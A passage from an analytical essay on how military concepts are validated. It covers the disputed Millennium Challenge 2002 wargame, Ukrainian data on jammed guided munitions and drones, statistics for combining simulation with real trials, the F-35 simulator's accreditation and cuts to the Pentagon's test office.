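The command defended the reset first by pointing to the position of the ships. Live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes close to shore. Kernan said the simulation moved Blue's simulated ships to match them, so Red suddenly had targets just off the coast. The navy complained that it would normally have kept its ships over the horizon.

Distance matters because a cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in just over a minute but takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100. A more distant ship gains less warning than those figures suggest, because its own radar can't detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. But the ship is harder to find, and its aircraft have more time to intercept the attack. Red could still have reached a fleet over the horizon, because one of its coastal missiles,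 the C-802, has a range of roughly 120 kilometres.

The model had been built for war on the open sea. When the controllers switched it on near commercial traffic, the simulated ships began shooting at civilian aircraft and vessels, so the controllers shut off the ships' defences. Kernan thought this might explain the cruise missile losses but said he had not yet studied the details. If he was right, Red's success was partly a simulator exploit. Van Riper may not have known this, as he wrote that filters on his side's workstations hid Blue's true positions.

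Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post sceptical of Van Riper, describes these two faults as a plausible cause of the fleet's loss, but notes that the command's final report does not mention them as the cause. It also describes a third account, in which Van Riper created forces out of nowhere, and says it can't establish which version is true.

Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, the officer who lost the fleet, had more reason than most to blame the software, but he told Zenko that Van Riper had attacked in a way the command was totally unprepared for, and that everyone had learned from it. According to the official report, Blue was caught off guard largely because it followed familiar US tactics. These statements support the view that Blue made real mistakes, but they don't show how many ships it would have lost if the model had been correct.

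The reset itself is easier to defend. According to Naval Gazing, it is not uncommon for Red to win an exercise early and for the controllers to reset it. Jones reports Zenko's narrower point that the live exercises in this case could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet. Thousands of people were waiting to train, and ending the exercise on the fourth day would have wasted most of the money. A reset does not harm the evidence if the analysts keep the first result and treat what follows as a new trial. But the exercise was not a fair trial of the concept after the reset, because the controllers decided much of Red's behaviour. The umpires of 1941 also used biased rules, but they had at least written them down before the armies met.

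Both sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Kernan said that in parts of the exercise, how quickly Blue's staff could plan mattered more than whether Blue won. One commander kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft, losing contact for only about 15 minutes while changing headquarters. Van Riper accepted that the exercise might have helped to develop such procedures, but he rejected its use as evidence that the concept would defeat a thinking enemy.

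Nobody has settled how the strike would have gone with the fleet farther out and its defences working. The command could have rerun the attack in simulation under several sets of assumptions, without live troops. Kernan said that simulation lets experimenters repeat an experiment until they have enough data. If the command ever did this for the opening strike, the result has not become part of the public debate. For now, neither 19 nor four is a good estimate of how many ships the fleet would have lost in a real war.

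### Iraq and the end of effects-based operations

The exercise was also preparation for a real war. Zenko writes that most participants thought it resembled the plans then being made to invade Iraq. Jones reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later asked Kernan which lessons from the exercise the United States should apply in Iraq.

Judged against the concept of Rapid Decisive Operations, the March 2003 invasion of Iraq was rapid but not decisive. US forces reached Baghdad in about three weeks, but an insurgency followed and American troops stayed for more than eight years. Jones thinks the exercise foreshadowed this, since Red had shown that simple methods could defeat advanced technology. That is fair as a general warning, but Red's opening strike was an attack on ships by a regular force and did not simulate an insurgency. Iraq in 2003 also lacked the chemical weapons and the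 strong anti-ship force that Red had.

The Naval Institute's column came closer to identifying the problem in October 2002. It warned that spending more on equipment for each soldier would mean having fewer soldiers, and that speed and firepower might not be enough against well-led mass armies. The danger in Iraq turned out to be different, but an occupation also needs many troops.

Kernan and Cash had doubts about effects-based operations soon after the exercise. At the September briefing, Kernan said that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations was not one of them, though he still expected it to become the basis of US doctrine after more work. His statement is hard to reconcile with Zenko's account, in which officials told the press that every major concept had been validated. Cash said he had once imagined giving a problem to a "smart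 box" and getting back courses of action. After trying to quantify diplomacy and economics, he thought the work depended far more on education and judgment.

The command kept promoting the idea for six more years. In August 2008 its new commander, General James Mattis, ordered it to stop using effects-based operations, operational net assessment and related terms in its training and doctrine. He argued that they assumed war was more predictable than it is and required unattainable knowledge of the enemy. He accepted that the approach could help in attacks on closed systems such as power grids. Some Air Force officers objected that he was discarding a method that had worked in bombing campaigns.

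Mattis based his guidance largely on experience of real wars, including Israel's 2006 campaign in Lebanon, so it does not prove that Van Riper was right about the fleet. But it supports the criticism of operational net assessment, which had given Blue's staff no warning in 2002.

### The 2026 Iran war

Closing a strait to trade is a very different task from sinking the fleet that guards it, so Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in the 2026 war does not by itself vindicate Red, although some commentators claim it does.

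Iran can stop trade through the strait just by making the voyage too dangerous for shipowners, crews and insurers. If a tanker and its cargo are worth $200 million and the chance of losing them on one passage is 1%, the expected loss is $2 million per voyage, before counting the danger to the crew. Many owners would wait, though a navy might accept the same risk to complete a mission. An attacker trying to sink a carrier group has to find moving warships and get enough missiles past their defences. Iran could therefore close the strait even if Red's opening strike would have failed completely.

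Iran did not sink a US carrier group in the war, but that does not show that Red's strike was impossible. Van Riper attacked by surprise, with the fleet already inside the Gulf. If commanders now keep carriers farther away because they fear such an attack, the war does not test whether it would work. Both sides' weapons have also changed a lot since 2002, so even a close repeat of the attack would be weak evidence of whether the 2002 simulation was accurate.

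The closure of the strait has more to do with the parts of Red's plan that the controllers blocked. Red had wanted to use mines and attacks from merchant ships before the exercise began, which might have shown how hard it is to keep the strait open. Blue secured the shipping lanes only after the controllers had taken over many of Red's decisions. The war gives more reason to doubt that result than to believe the simulated loss of 19 ships.

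## Feedback from the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence than the single disputed opening strike of Millennium Challenge 2002. Since February 2022, both armies have used some weapons thousands of times against an enemy trying to counter them, and drone crews have filmed many of the results. This feedback has corrected some confident test reports, but it has often gone out of date within months or even weeks.

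Most of the feedback from the war in Ukraine concerns weapons and tactics, but it still matters for operational concepts because they rest on assumptions about weapons. The island defenders' plan, for example, needs missiles that still hit supply ships in the second week, after the invader has had time to study the missiles.

### Guided shells and bombs under jamming

Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers towards a target's coordinates using GPS signals and its own motion sensors. The US Army tested a new version in Arizona in early 2014. According to *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), half the shells landed within 2 metres of the aim point, while the Army required only 10 metres. The testers had also considered GPS jamming, and the shell met the requirement with or without it.

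*Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) reports that 70% of Ukraine's satellite-guided Excalibur shells initially hit their targets, and that most of the misses came from wrong coordinates supplied by the people calling for fire. By August 2023, only 6% hit. Watling and Sylvia blame Russian electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt enemy equipment. A jammer drowns out the weak satellite signal, while a spoofer sends a false one that makes the shell miscalculate its position.

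Other figures come from confidential Ukrainian assessments. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that more than 50% of the shells hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10% several months later. Kyiv Post cites a New York Times report that covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, described a much faster decline to Congress, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, as quoted by the blog Isegoria (2024).

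The accounts differ on the speed of the decline but not on its size. The starting figures of 70% and 55% could both be right if the decline had begun before January 2023. Patt's figure of six weeks is harder to reconcile with a decline over seven months, unless he meant one part of the front or the period of steepest decline.

The later figures are also less certain. The Washington Post notes that gunners fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period, and that often nobody saw where they landed. Kyiv Post points out that the reports do not define a hit, and suggests that wrong target heights or skipped programming steps may have caused some misses. The reported costs also don't quite match the hit rates. The New York Times reported that the cost of a successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, when one shell in 19 hit. That implies about $100,000 per shell, so the earlier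 cost of $300,000 would mean one success in three shells, not 55%.

The Ukrainian officials who discussed the assessments wanted upgrades, so they had a reason to emphasise failure. But Ukraine's gunners stopped using the shell, partly because it was slow to program, and the officials said Washington stopped supplying it because of its failure rate. These decisions make a steep decline credible even if the 6% figure is not exact.

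DOT&E's published summary does not describe the strength or type of jamming in the 2014 test. Those details matter because jammers differ in power, position and signal, and the Russians could adjust theirs after seeing what worked. A simulator that kept using Excalibur's early hit rate would have overstated the shell's accuracy about tenfold by August 2023.

Some weapons performed better. According to the Ukrainian assessments, nearly 90% of GBU-39 bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets, but Ukrainian officials said the ground-launched version was ineffective. British Storm Shadow missiles were less vulnerable to jamming because they also navigate by comparing the terrain below with a stored map.

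One official called the rockets fired from US HIMARS launchers "completely ineffective" after Russia deployed its jammers, but the Post reported that Kyiv still considered them effective. Jamming could make the rockets miss by 15 metres or more, which is a much bigger problem against a narrow pontoon bridge than against a large ammunition depot. A staff assessing a concept that uses such rockets would therefore need to know the size of the error and the intended targets.

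### One adaptation cycle with dates

The best-dated example of both sides adapting concerns the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one. The Washington Post gives this sequence from the Ukrainian assessments:

- In February 2023, Ukraine introduced the bombs and surprised the Russians.
- Within weeks, jamming reduced their success rate. Bombs missed by anything from 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres.
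- Ukraine reported the problem, and in May the United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance systems that resisted jamming better.
- Russia increased its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July.

The first repair therefore arrived about three months after the bomb, and the Russian response took effect about two months later. The bomb remained useful, since its hit rate was above 60% for much of the year. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents that raised similar concerns about Russian electronic warfare.

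Some of the misses may have had another cause. The US Air Force expects half of these bombs to land within 30 metres of the target even without GPS, as long as the aircraft gives them an accurate position before release, so a miss of 20 metres is normal but one of 1.2 kilometres is not. Kyiv Post questions whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed fighters could pass on the encrypted GPS data that Western aircraft provide. If they couldn't, the American accuracy figures were for a different combination of bomb and aircraft from Ukraine's.

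Russia has also modified its Shahed attack drones to counter Ukraine's jamming and the mobile teams that shoot drones down, according to testimony to a US commission by the Washington think tank FDD (2025). A higher percentage of the drones then got through, but Russia was also launching more of them, which may have overloaded the defences.

### Western drones at the front

Most drones need a radio link to an operator, which an enemy can jam. The German company Helsing designed its HX-2 attack drone to use AI to keep operating without that link. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. According to the report, the drones had trouble taking off, lacked some of the AI components for autonomous control, and lost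 contact with their operators near the front because of jamming. bb.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026) cites the presentation as showing that only 25% of the drones took off successfully in tests with one Ukrainian brigade.

Helsing (2026) called the report misleading. It said that the front-line tests had succeeded, that the unit involved had then asked for more than 1,000 drones, and that the HX-2 had hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. Those hit rates could be compatible with the German figure if they counted only drones that took off. If 25 of 100 drones took off and all 25 hit, the hit rate would be 100% even though 75 drones never took off. But Helsing also disputes the take-off failures, so different counting can't explain the whole disagreement.

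Later reports were more favourable. InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026), summarising an article in the German newspaper Welt, describes a US Army exercise in Lithuania with jamming similar to Russia's. An American reconnaissance drone could not work effectively there, so soldiers used the HX-2 to find and track targets as well as to attack them. Helsing says it had substantially modernised the HX-2 using combat experience.

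Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reported in October that more Ukrainian units wanted the drone. 24 Kanal's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг* reports claims that operators had flown thousands of combat sorties with it since October 2025 and found it highly resistant to jamming, but also cites Ukrainian analysts who warn that these claims are hard to verify independently.

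The HX-2 shows roughly how long half of a drone adaptation cycle can take. At most seven months passed between the German presentation and the first report that the drone could withstand such jamming. Helsing has not said when it made the changes, and no Russian countermeasure to the improved version has become public.

*German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that two German attack drones passed live-fire trials in November 2026. A live-fire trial can show that a drone takes off and hits a target, but it can't test the drone against forms of jamming the enemy hasn't used yet.

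Anduril, an American company, had similar trouble with its Altius drone. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine's security service stopped using the drones in 2024 because they lost contact and missed targets. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

Jamming was not the only problem. Reuters reported that two more Altius drones failed in US Air Force tests in November 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes one falling uncontrollably from 2.4 kilometres. Anduril told Semafor that such failures are part of innovation by trial and error. This is a fair defence of a test programme, but it does not support a claim that a drone is ready for battle.

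According to DroneXL (2025), Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that 96% of the one million drones sent to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine. That share depends on price and supply as well as performance, so it does not prove that Western drones were worse. 24 Kanal reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet drones in the summer of 2026, which suggests that foreign drones can be useful there in large numbers.

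### How long an advantage lasts

Published estimates of the time between changes run from two weeks to a year:

| What the estimate measures | Time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak effectiveness of a new weapon | About 2 weeks | Daniel Patt |
| JDAM: improved guidance to lowest hit rate | About 2 months | Ukrainian assessments |
| Use of a radio before it needs reprogramming or replacing | About 3 months | Daniel Patt |
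| Excalibur: fall from 55% to 6% | 7 months | Ukrainian assessments |
| Decline of weapons that still worked in 2024 | Within a year | Forecast by Ukrainian officials |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. A weapon may pass its peak after two weeks and remain useful for months, as the JDAM did. Patt's two estimates are the most convenient for planning, but the press reports that quote them don't explain how he calculated them.

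SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025), a US think-tank study, finds that Russia and Ukraine have both become faster at learning during the war. One technical reason, according to Watling and Sylvia, is that armies increasingly use radios that operators can reprogram for many jamming tasks, and algorithms can generate large numbers of jamming signals for particular targets. A side that once needed new equipment may therefore need only new software, so cycle times from 2023 may be too long for a war in 2026.

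### How combat data return to developers

Ukraine collects far more combat footage than any test programme could. The Japan Times (2024) reports that OCHI, a nonprofit system, had gathered two million hours of video from over 15,000 drone crews. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that more than five terabytes of new footage arrive every day. Ukraine also keeps systematic combat statistics and gives units points for strikes they can prove on video. Units exchange these points for equipment.

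Before a company can use this footage to train an AI model, someone has to annotate it, for example by marking a tank in each frame. The company trains a model on part of the annotated footage and tests it on the rest. Drones carrying the new model then record more footage, including examples of its mistakes.

Ukraine opened these data to companies and allies in stages. In January 2026, it launched the Brave1 Dataroom, built with the American company Palantir, where Ukrainian firms can train and validate their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 firms had access, according to *Development of interceptor drones*. They work with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, taken with different sensors in varied weather and at different times of day. One main purpose is to help interceptor drones find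 Shaheds.

Allies gained access to Ukraine's battlefield data on 12 March. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* describes millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine agreed in September to let up to 12 British defence companies train models on five million frames. The companies use a platform called Avengers Labs, and the data stay inside it. Livingstone (2026) also describes the arrangement in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

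Keeping the data on the platform protects military secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to check what is missing. Ukraine also has an interest in advertising the data's value. Fedorov calls the data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) also describes the data as strategic leverage.

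CEPA, a think tank, describes Ukraine's offer as experience that no simulation or peacetime exercise can replicate. This claim is strong for images of real camouflaged vehicles but weaker for campaign planning. The announcements mainly describe models that recognise targets, guide drones or navigate without GPS. The closest use to planning is in DELTA, a Ukrainian military system that uses AI to help forecast enemy actions, but the published description gives no measure of the forecasts' accuracy.

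None of the announcements mentions using the data to correct a combat simulator, although the US project Ender's Foundry aims to connect simulation with operations in this way. Developers could use the data to estimate how far away a drone can recognise a truck, how often it loses contact in a jammed area, and how long crews take to attack after finding a target. They could then set the simulator to those values and test it against records of later fighting that they had not used to tune it.

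### What the records leave out

Failures are more likely than successes to go unrecorded. When a jammer cuts a drone's video link, the recording may end before anyone can see what happened. If 30 of 100 attacks hit, and crews save usable video of 90% of the hits but only 40% of the misses, the archive will contain 27 hits and 28 misses. An analyst who counts the videos will then estimate a hit rate of 49% instead of 30%. Rewarding crews for filmed strikes could widen this gap.

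Soldiers also stop using weapons that fail. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said in April 2024 that troops in serious danger will try something three times and "then they just throw it aside", as the Post reported the next month. This is sensible, but it leaves developers with few examples of the failure they need to understand. Developers can recover some of the missing information by logging every launch, including those without video, and asking crews why they abandoned a weapon.

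Footage also shows what enemy soldiers did but not what they intended. A column that turns back may have met a mined road, received new orders or completed a feint. Combat records can't show how the enemy would have responded to a concept that Ukraine never tried. The best counter to a new concept may never have appeared in the war, so the records reveal little about how exploitable that concept is.

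Ukraine's conditions also differ from those elsewhere. SCSP recommends that the Pentagon develop ways to translate lessons from Ukraine for the Pacific and other theatres. Training data on Russian trucks among fields and tree lines may be of little use to a model that has to find supply ships off an island. The Washington Post notes that a more advanced air force and better electronic countermeasures might also spare the US military some of Ukraine's difficulties. Using Ukrainian hit rates without adjustment in a model of a Pacific war could therefore make it too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others.

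### When feedback arrives too late

Feedback is useful only if the update it produces reaches the front before the enemy changes again. The timing condition is

t_collect + t_retrain + t_field < t_enemy

The first three terms are the times needed to collect enough data after an enemy change, retrain and recheck the system or concept, and deliver the result to the forces. The last term is the time between enemy changes. If the left side is larger, the newly validated concept is out of date when it arrives.

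Patt estimates that a radio lasts about three months before Russian electronic warfare forces a change. If, for illustration, collection takes 30 days of that 90-day cycle, retraining and checking 20, and delivery 25, the update arrives on day 75 and stays current for 15 days, or about 17% of the cycle. If AI cuts retraining and checking to two days, the update arrives on day 57 and stays current for 33 days, or about 37%. But if the enemy changes every two weeks, even instant retraining and checking doesn't help, because collection and delivery still take 55 days.

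AI can shorten the work between observation and delivery. It can sort footage, label images, retrain a model and rerun a simulation with new settings. It can also help with some of the collection, for example by spotting an unusual cluster of failures before a human analyst does. SCSP expects AI to combine scattered lessons and speed up their analysis.

Data from the war can still be collected only as fast as events occur, however much computing power is available. If Excalibur's hit rate were still 55%, the chance of at most one hit in ten shots would be below 1%, so gunners could notice a collapse almost at once. A fall from 55% to 45% is much harder to detect. An analyst would need about 390 observed shots before the change and 390 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Ukraine's gunners fired an average of about 330 of the shells a month, so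 the second group would have taken about five weeks to fire. Large offensives provide far fewer observations than artillery fire.

Delivery depends partly on factories, transport, training and official approval. A US defence official told the Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukrainian officials complained of bureaucracy. Both accounts could be right, since a software patch can reach the front much faster than a new antenna. RUSI's *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare is Critical for NATO’s Airpower Edge* argues that Europe needs far more capacity to update its aircraft's electronic warfare data quickly because Russia is changing its radars and jammers faster.

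A force can sometimes avoid waiting by preparing for several enemy responses. It could test a drone against many kinds of jamming, or give it a second means of navigation, as the Storm Shadow has. This protects only against responses that the designers consider. A combat trial can reveal others, but it also shows the enemy what to counter, a problem that engineers testing a robot don't have.

Different parts of a concept also become outdated at different speeds. Russian jamming may change in weeks, but roads, harbour depths and a truck's fuel consumption change slowly. A concept that depends on one radio link throughout a campaign could fail after a single update to enemy jamming, while one that can use couriers, cables and several radio bands might survive many. A staff would therefore need to apply the timing condition separately to each assumption that could change the result.

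The length of the war matters too. The island defenders planned to win in about two weeks, which is how long Patt estimates a new weapon stays at its peak. They might win with a surprise that the invader has no time to counter, but they would have almost no time to correct their own mistakes.

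## How far simulation can replace real trials

Suppose a force's current operational concept wins half of its engagements, and a staff wants to know whether a new one wins 60%. To find out, it needs about 194 independent real trials of the new concept:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the new concept is no different from the old one. The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the improvement, if it is real, at 80%. Detecting an improvement of five points instead of ten would take about 780 trials. If the staff also has to measure the old concept's win rate, detecting a ten-point improvement takes about 388 trials of each concept.

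Simulation can reduce these numbers. The staff pairs each real trial with a simulated run of the same engagement, and also simulates many engagements that it has not tried in reality. A statistical method called control variates then combines the results:

estimate = R − β × (S_paired − S_all)

R is the win rate in the real trials, S_paired is the simulated win rate in those same engagements, and S_all is the simulated win rate over all engagements. β sets the size of the correction. For example, a concept might win 33 of 50 real trials, or 66%. If its simulated win rate is 80% in those 50 engagements but 75% over all engagements, the real trials were probably a little easier than usual. With β at 0.8, the estimate falls to 62%. If the simulator overstates the concept's chances by the same amount in every engagement, the estimate doesn't change, because the error is in both S terms and cancels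 out.

With unlimited simulated runs and the best value of β, the number of real trials needed falls to 1 − ρ² times the number needed without simulation. The correlation ρ measures how well the simulator predicts which engagements the concept will win.

| Correlation ρ | Real trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 146 |
| 0.8 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 19 |

Chance can keep ρ low even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose a concept wins 90% of its engagements in good weather and 30% in bad weather, and the two are equally common. A perfect simulator can give those percentages but can't predict who will win on a particular day. ρ then can't exceed 0.61, and the staff still needs about 121 real trials.

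### Why the correlation itself needs real trials

ρ measures the correlation between simulated and real results, so nobody can calculate it from simulated runs alone. It can also be very low. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes 200 real tests of how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, each paired with a simulated run, plus 400 unpaired simulated runs. The correlation was only 0.07, so the simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by about 0.3%. A learned formula that took the commanded speed into account raised the reduction to about 6%.

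Some much better results concern a different correlation. *RoboWorld* (2026) tests eight robot control policies in a learned simulator, which predicts what the robot would observe after each action. Its ranking closely matches a real-world leaderboard, and the comparison took only 100 hours of processor time on H100 chips. This correlation is based on the average scores of different policies, as in the wall-sliding study by Kadian and colleagues, so it doesn't belong in the formula above. It could still help a staff that only wants to rank its concepts, but confirming the simulated ranking required the real-world leaderboard.

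A small number of real trials gives only a rough estimate of ρ. If 19 pairs show a correlation of 0.95, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.98, and the number of trials needed could be from 7 to 46. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that with few real trials, an optimistic choice of β can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often.

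For whole campaigns, the estimated correlation between simulated and real results is close to useless. If four campaigns showed a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.70 to above 0.99. Splitting each campaign into days doesn't solve this, because the days aren't independent. A force that loses its fuel depot on day three fights every later day without it. A correlation measured on familiar concepts may also be too high for concepts found by a search, since the search favours those that the simulator overrates.

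Pairing requires the simulator to start from the same situation as the real trial. The method in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) resets the simulator to each situation recorded on the real system and repeats the same action. Resetting a simulated robot means entering the positions and speeds of its joints, but resetting a simulated campaign would mean entering the enemy's ammunition, orders and morale, which a staff may not learn until it can read the enemy's archives after the war.

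### Substitutes for war

A force at peace can test components, hold instrumented exercises, study other countries' wars and learn from limited operations of its own. Each of these provides more realistic evidence than the one before, but gives the force less control over the conditions.

Component tests are the easiest to repeat. The island defenders could have a launcher crew fire, move and hide 194 times in a few weeks, and measure how the crew's time changes at night or after two days without sleep. But a concept can fail even if every component passes, because small errors add up over a campaign and because the enemy does not take part in the test.

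In an instrumented exercise, whole units face each other while equipment records their positions and simulated shots. Such trials are scarce even for the best-funded weapons. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports 15 mission trials of one version of the fighter's software in the 2022 fiscal year. At that rate, 194 trials would take about 13 years. Testers also had to reschedule some trials because poor preparation and faulty instrumentation had made them invalid.

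Exercises are also limited in scale. In the US Navy briefing *Joint Simulation Environment*, Smith (2018) says open-air ranges can't accommodate a significant percentage of the F-35's operational test points. He also warns that testers can no longer extrapolate from fights between a few aircraft to large battles.

Other countries' wars provide a real enemy and sometimes thousands of engagements, as in Ukraine. But the observer can't choose which concept gets tested, and the most useful records may be secret. An island state could learn from Ukraine how a Russian jammer affects a drone, but not how well its own plan to let the first wave of invaders land would work.

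Limited operations test a force's own commanders, equipment and supply system against people who fight back. But governments usually choose opponents they expect to beat, so the hardest conditions are missing. From 2015, Russian pilots flew in Syria against opponents with almost no air defences, which gave them little practice for facing Ukraine's many long-range anti-aircraft missiles in 2022. Limited operations also let other potential enemies watch how the force fights.

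None of these substitutes tests a whole concept against the enemy it was designed for. A staff can combine them in a simulator, but it then has to validate how the simulator combines them.

### What it took to validate the F-35 simulator

The F-35 programme officially used a simulator in place of some real trials. The US government wanted to know whether the aircraft could counter the best Russian and Chinese air defences and fighters, but its test ranges did not have the newest ones. In an earlier annual report, DOT&E described the Joint Simulation Environment as the only adequate place to evaluate this "other than actual combat against near-peer adversaries". The environment runs in real time because pilots fly in it, using networked simulators against simulated threats, unlike the simulators used for AI search.

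The work took far longer than planned. In 2015 the programme office took over development from Lockheed Martin, which had been working on an earlier version. The original goal was to run the tests in 2017 (The Japan Times, 2021), but technical problems and then the pandemic repeatedly delayed them.

To validate the simulator, engineers compared its results with F-35 flight tests. According to DOT&E, they checked both the separate components and the complete system. GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, developed tools for comparing the two sets of data, including how the aircraft combines information from its sensors. The EurAsian Times' *‘Critical Testing’ To Check F-35 Stealth Fighter’s Survivability Against Chinese J-20* reports that the validation used 88 packages of evidence.

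By October 2022, 74% of the component packages were likely to pass. The team was then focusing on whether the models interacted correctly, since an accurate radar model and an accurate missile model can still produce a wrong result if one passes information to the other too quickly. According to AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre, the schedule kept slipping until late 2022. The aircraft's operational testers then joined the validation team and took over managing the simulator, which sped up the work.

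An executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, according to the next DOT&E report. It still had 65 known deficiencies, some of them in the models of the F-35 and of enemy systems. DOT&E assessed the measures for dealing with them and judged that the tests would be adequate. The pilots finished all 64 trials in three weeks, by 21 September. The government had been developing and validating the simulator for eight years. By the time the trials ended, industry had built more than 900 F-35s, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

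The simulator replaced 64 real trials, or 42% of the required mission trials, which implies about 152 trials in total and about 88 in the air. But 64 is a small sample, and the testers divided it among three groups of missions, the largest with 31 trials. If each trial had been only a win or a loss, 31 trials would reliably distinguish a 50% chance of winning from a chance of about 74%, but not from one of 60%. The testers recorded much more than wins and losses, so they could learn more than this comparison suggests.

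Flight tests could also validate only part of the simulator. They could show whether the simulated F-35 behaved like the real one, but not whether a simulated enemy missile matched the real missile if no test range had one. Models of enemy weapons presumably relied on intelligence, which an enemy can distort.

The validation did not last, either, because the aircraft was already receiving new software and hardware. DOT&E wrote that the simulator needed new models of both, along with updated weapons and ground threats. A campaign simulator would have hundreds of such parts on each side, many changing every year. The Air Force test centre, which describes the F-35 simulator as a supplement to open-air testing, wants to use it to develop and validate tactics for other aircraft. That seems realistic as long as flight tests continue.

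### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered large staff cuts at DOT&E, the office that had reported the F-35 simulator's deficiencies. Test teams from the armed services carry out operational tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, observes the tests and reports the results. The cuts therefore affect independent checking more directly than the number of trials.

The office had 94 staff, 82 civilian and 12 military. The memo left it with 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) adds one senior leader to those figures, but the memo, as quoted by DefenseScoop, seems to include that person in the 30 civilians. Either way, the office lost about half its staff and more than 60% of its civilian posts.

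Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the cuts to the Pentagon's test office to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). In a reply published in June, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the decision would cost lives, and her office recalled that Congress had needed independent information because the services were not testing weapons adequately (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In October, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

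Staff numbers alone can't settle this argument, because some of the work may have been redundant. But wider use of AI search would create more work for such an office, because each new simulator would need its own validation. The people who build a simulator are also under pressure to declare it ready.

### The case that real feedback stays scarce

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve at important tasks. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero needed only a few hours. Self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving on real roads could expand on the last.

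Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in other consequential tasks that "cannot easily be simulated". They think new knowledge about people and organisations will probably require experiments, which society should not let AI developers expand quickly. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems and would remain even if AI could improve itself.

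One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that appeared accurate in its developer's tests on past records but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The records included this, but the tool needed to make its prediction before the doctor acted. Dinges's best fit to Kursk had a similar weakness, because it depended on knowing which units would be engaged each day.

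Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. One of the limits they describe is weaker in war. No regulator would let a car company lose thousands of vehicles to improve its software, but armies in Ukraine accept the loss of thousands of drones every month.

Other limits are stronger in war than in medicine. An enemy hides weapons and stages false exercises to mislead its opponent, whereas a patient doesn't try to mislead the hospital. Some of the information doesn't exist yet. The invader's leaders may not know whether they would fight on after losing half their supply ships, so a spy who read all their documents could not find out. If there is a 50% chance that they would fight on, even a perfect forecast could only give that probability, and the defenders would have to prepare for both outcomes. Major wars are also rare, and each one changes the weapons and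 armies before the next.

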